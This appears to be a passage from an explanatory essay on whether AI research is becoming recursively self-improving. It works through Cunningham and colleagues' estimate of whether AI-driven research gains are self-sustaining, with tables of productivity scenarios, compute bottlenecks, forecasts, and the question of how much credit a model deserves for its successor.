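The second improvement takes ten days less but uses four times as much machine work. This is a recursive gain when measured by human work, but a loss when measured by machine work. The machines have also become the bottleneck, so cutting human work further would save no time unless the laboratory bought more computers.

A laboratory's faster progress is therefore weak evidence of recursive gain. Sunehag also notes that developers recorded 7.38 billion commits, or saved changes to code, on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code will help train later models. The increase shows that people and machines are doing much more work, but not that each improvement takes less work.

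### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is the same kind of condition as a reproduction number above 1, but they base it on available measurements. A better model makes research more productive, that research yields better algorithms, and the algorithms make the next model better. The acceleration sustains itself if

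$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1.$$

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. ε is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The last number comes from the relation between training compute and index scores, in which doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. This calculation is based on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

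With *r* equal to 1, ε must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit of AI to engineers was still doubtful. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's researchers reported for Mythos Preview, then each point was worth

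$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%.$$

On these figures, an extra point of capability leads to research that adds about 0.56 of a point to later models, which leads to another 0.32 of a point, and so on. The gains shrink each time but add up to about 2.3 points, including the original point, so feedback too weak to sustain itself could still more than double the effect of an outside improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples each year, this higher figure raises *r* to about 2.1 and changes the conclusion.

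| Rise in productivity over 16 points | Points returned per point, if efficiency triples each year | Points returned per point, if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only the most generous combination gives a result above 1. That combination is also unlikely, because research effort has probably grown more than threefold recently, which would mean that each unit of effort yields less than this calculation assumes. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising. They conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, but could become so in the near future.

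Limited compute could slow AI systems' work on improving AI. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other work outside final training runs. If thousands of AI systems doing research have to share the same computers, most of them may end up waiting to run experiments. Some better algorithms also help mainly in large training runs, so discovering them may be of little use until the laboratory has more compute.

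AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to 55%, and making that stage free would only lower it to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress looks self-sustaining for a while, then slows unless AI also starts to improve the other stage.

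The model by Cunningham and colleagues also allows for a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising AI but not much better at other things. Optimisation is easy to check, whereas developing a model that learns efficiently in an unfamiliar setting may need ideas that don't show up in any quick test. The recursion claim could then be true of optimisation but not of general capability. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they add that narrow progress could produce an algorithm with much wider uses.

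Forecasters disagree about how soon any of this will happen. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. These predictions are about different events, because a system could build its successor without help even if each generation were harder to improve than the last.

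### Who makes the successor

A more capable Claude is partly the work of people, even when an earlier Claude writes most of the code for it. Anthropic's staff choose what to build and pay for the computers. Sunehag points out that training also draws on public code, and that companies such as Scale AI work with experts to turn professional knowledge into training tasks.

One way to test whether part of a system contributed to its successor is to change that part and see how the successor differs. In STOP, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 turned improvement into decline, so the model's ability was essential. But removing the scoring program would also have ended the improvement, so GPT-4 doesn't deserve all the credit. If research output is proportional to the product of staff, compute and model quality, halving any one of them halves the output, and the output can't be meaningfully divided into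 percentages due to each.

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, a small increase in any input raises research effort in proportion to that input's share of the research budget. If running AI agents takes 10% of the budget, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by about 0.1%. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the real share. It would be a better guide to the model's role than the share of the code it writes, because it reflects what the laboratory is willing to pay for the model's help.

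In experiments on scaffolds, it is clearer what makes the successor, but the successor is less impressive. According to *Dalek* (2026), "who changes whom" differs among these systems, depending on whether the model edits a separate program, its own program or the procedure that makes the edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent writes the next agent's code. But the agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment all used the same Claude model, which people had trained at far greater expense. Its weights held nearly all the knowledge that the successor used, and no agent in the archive could change them.
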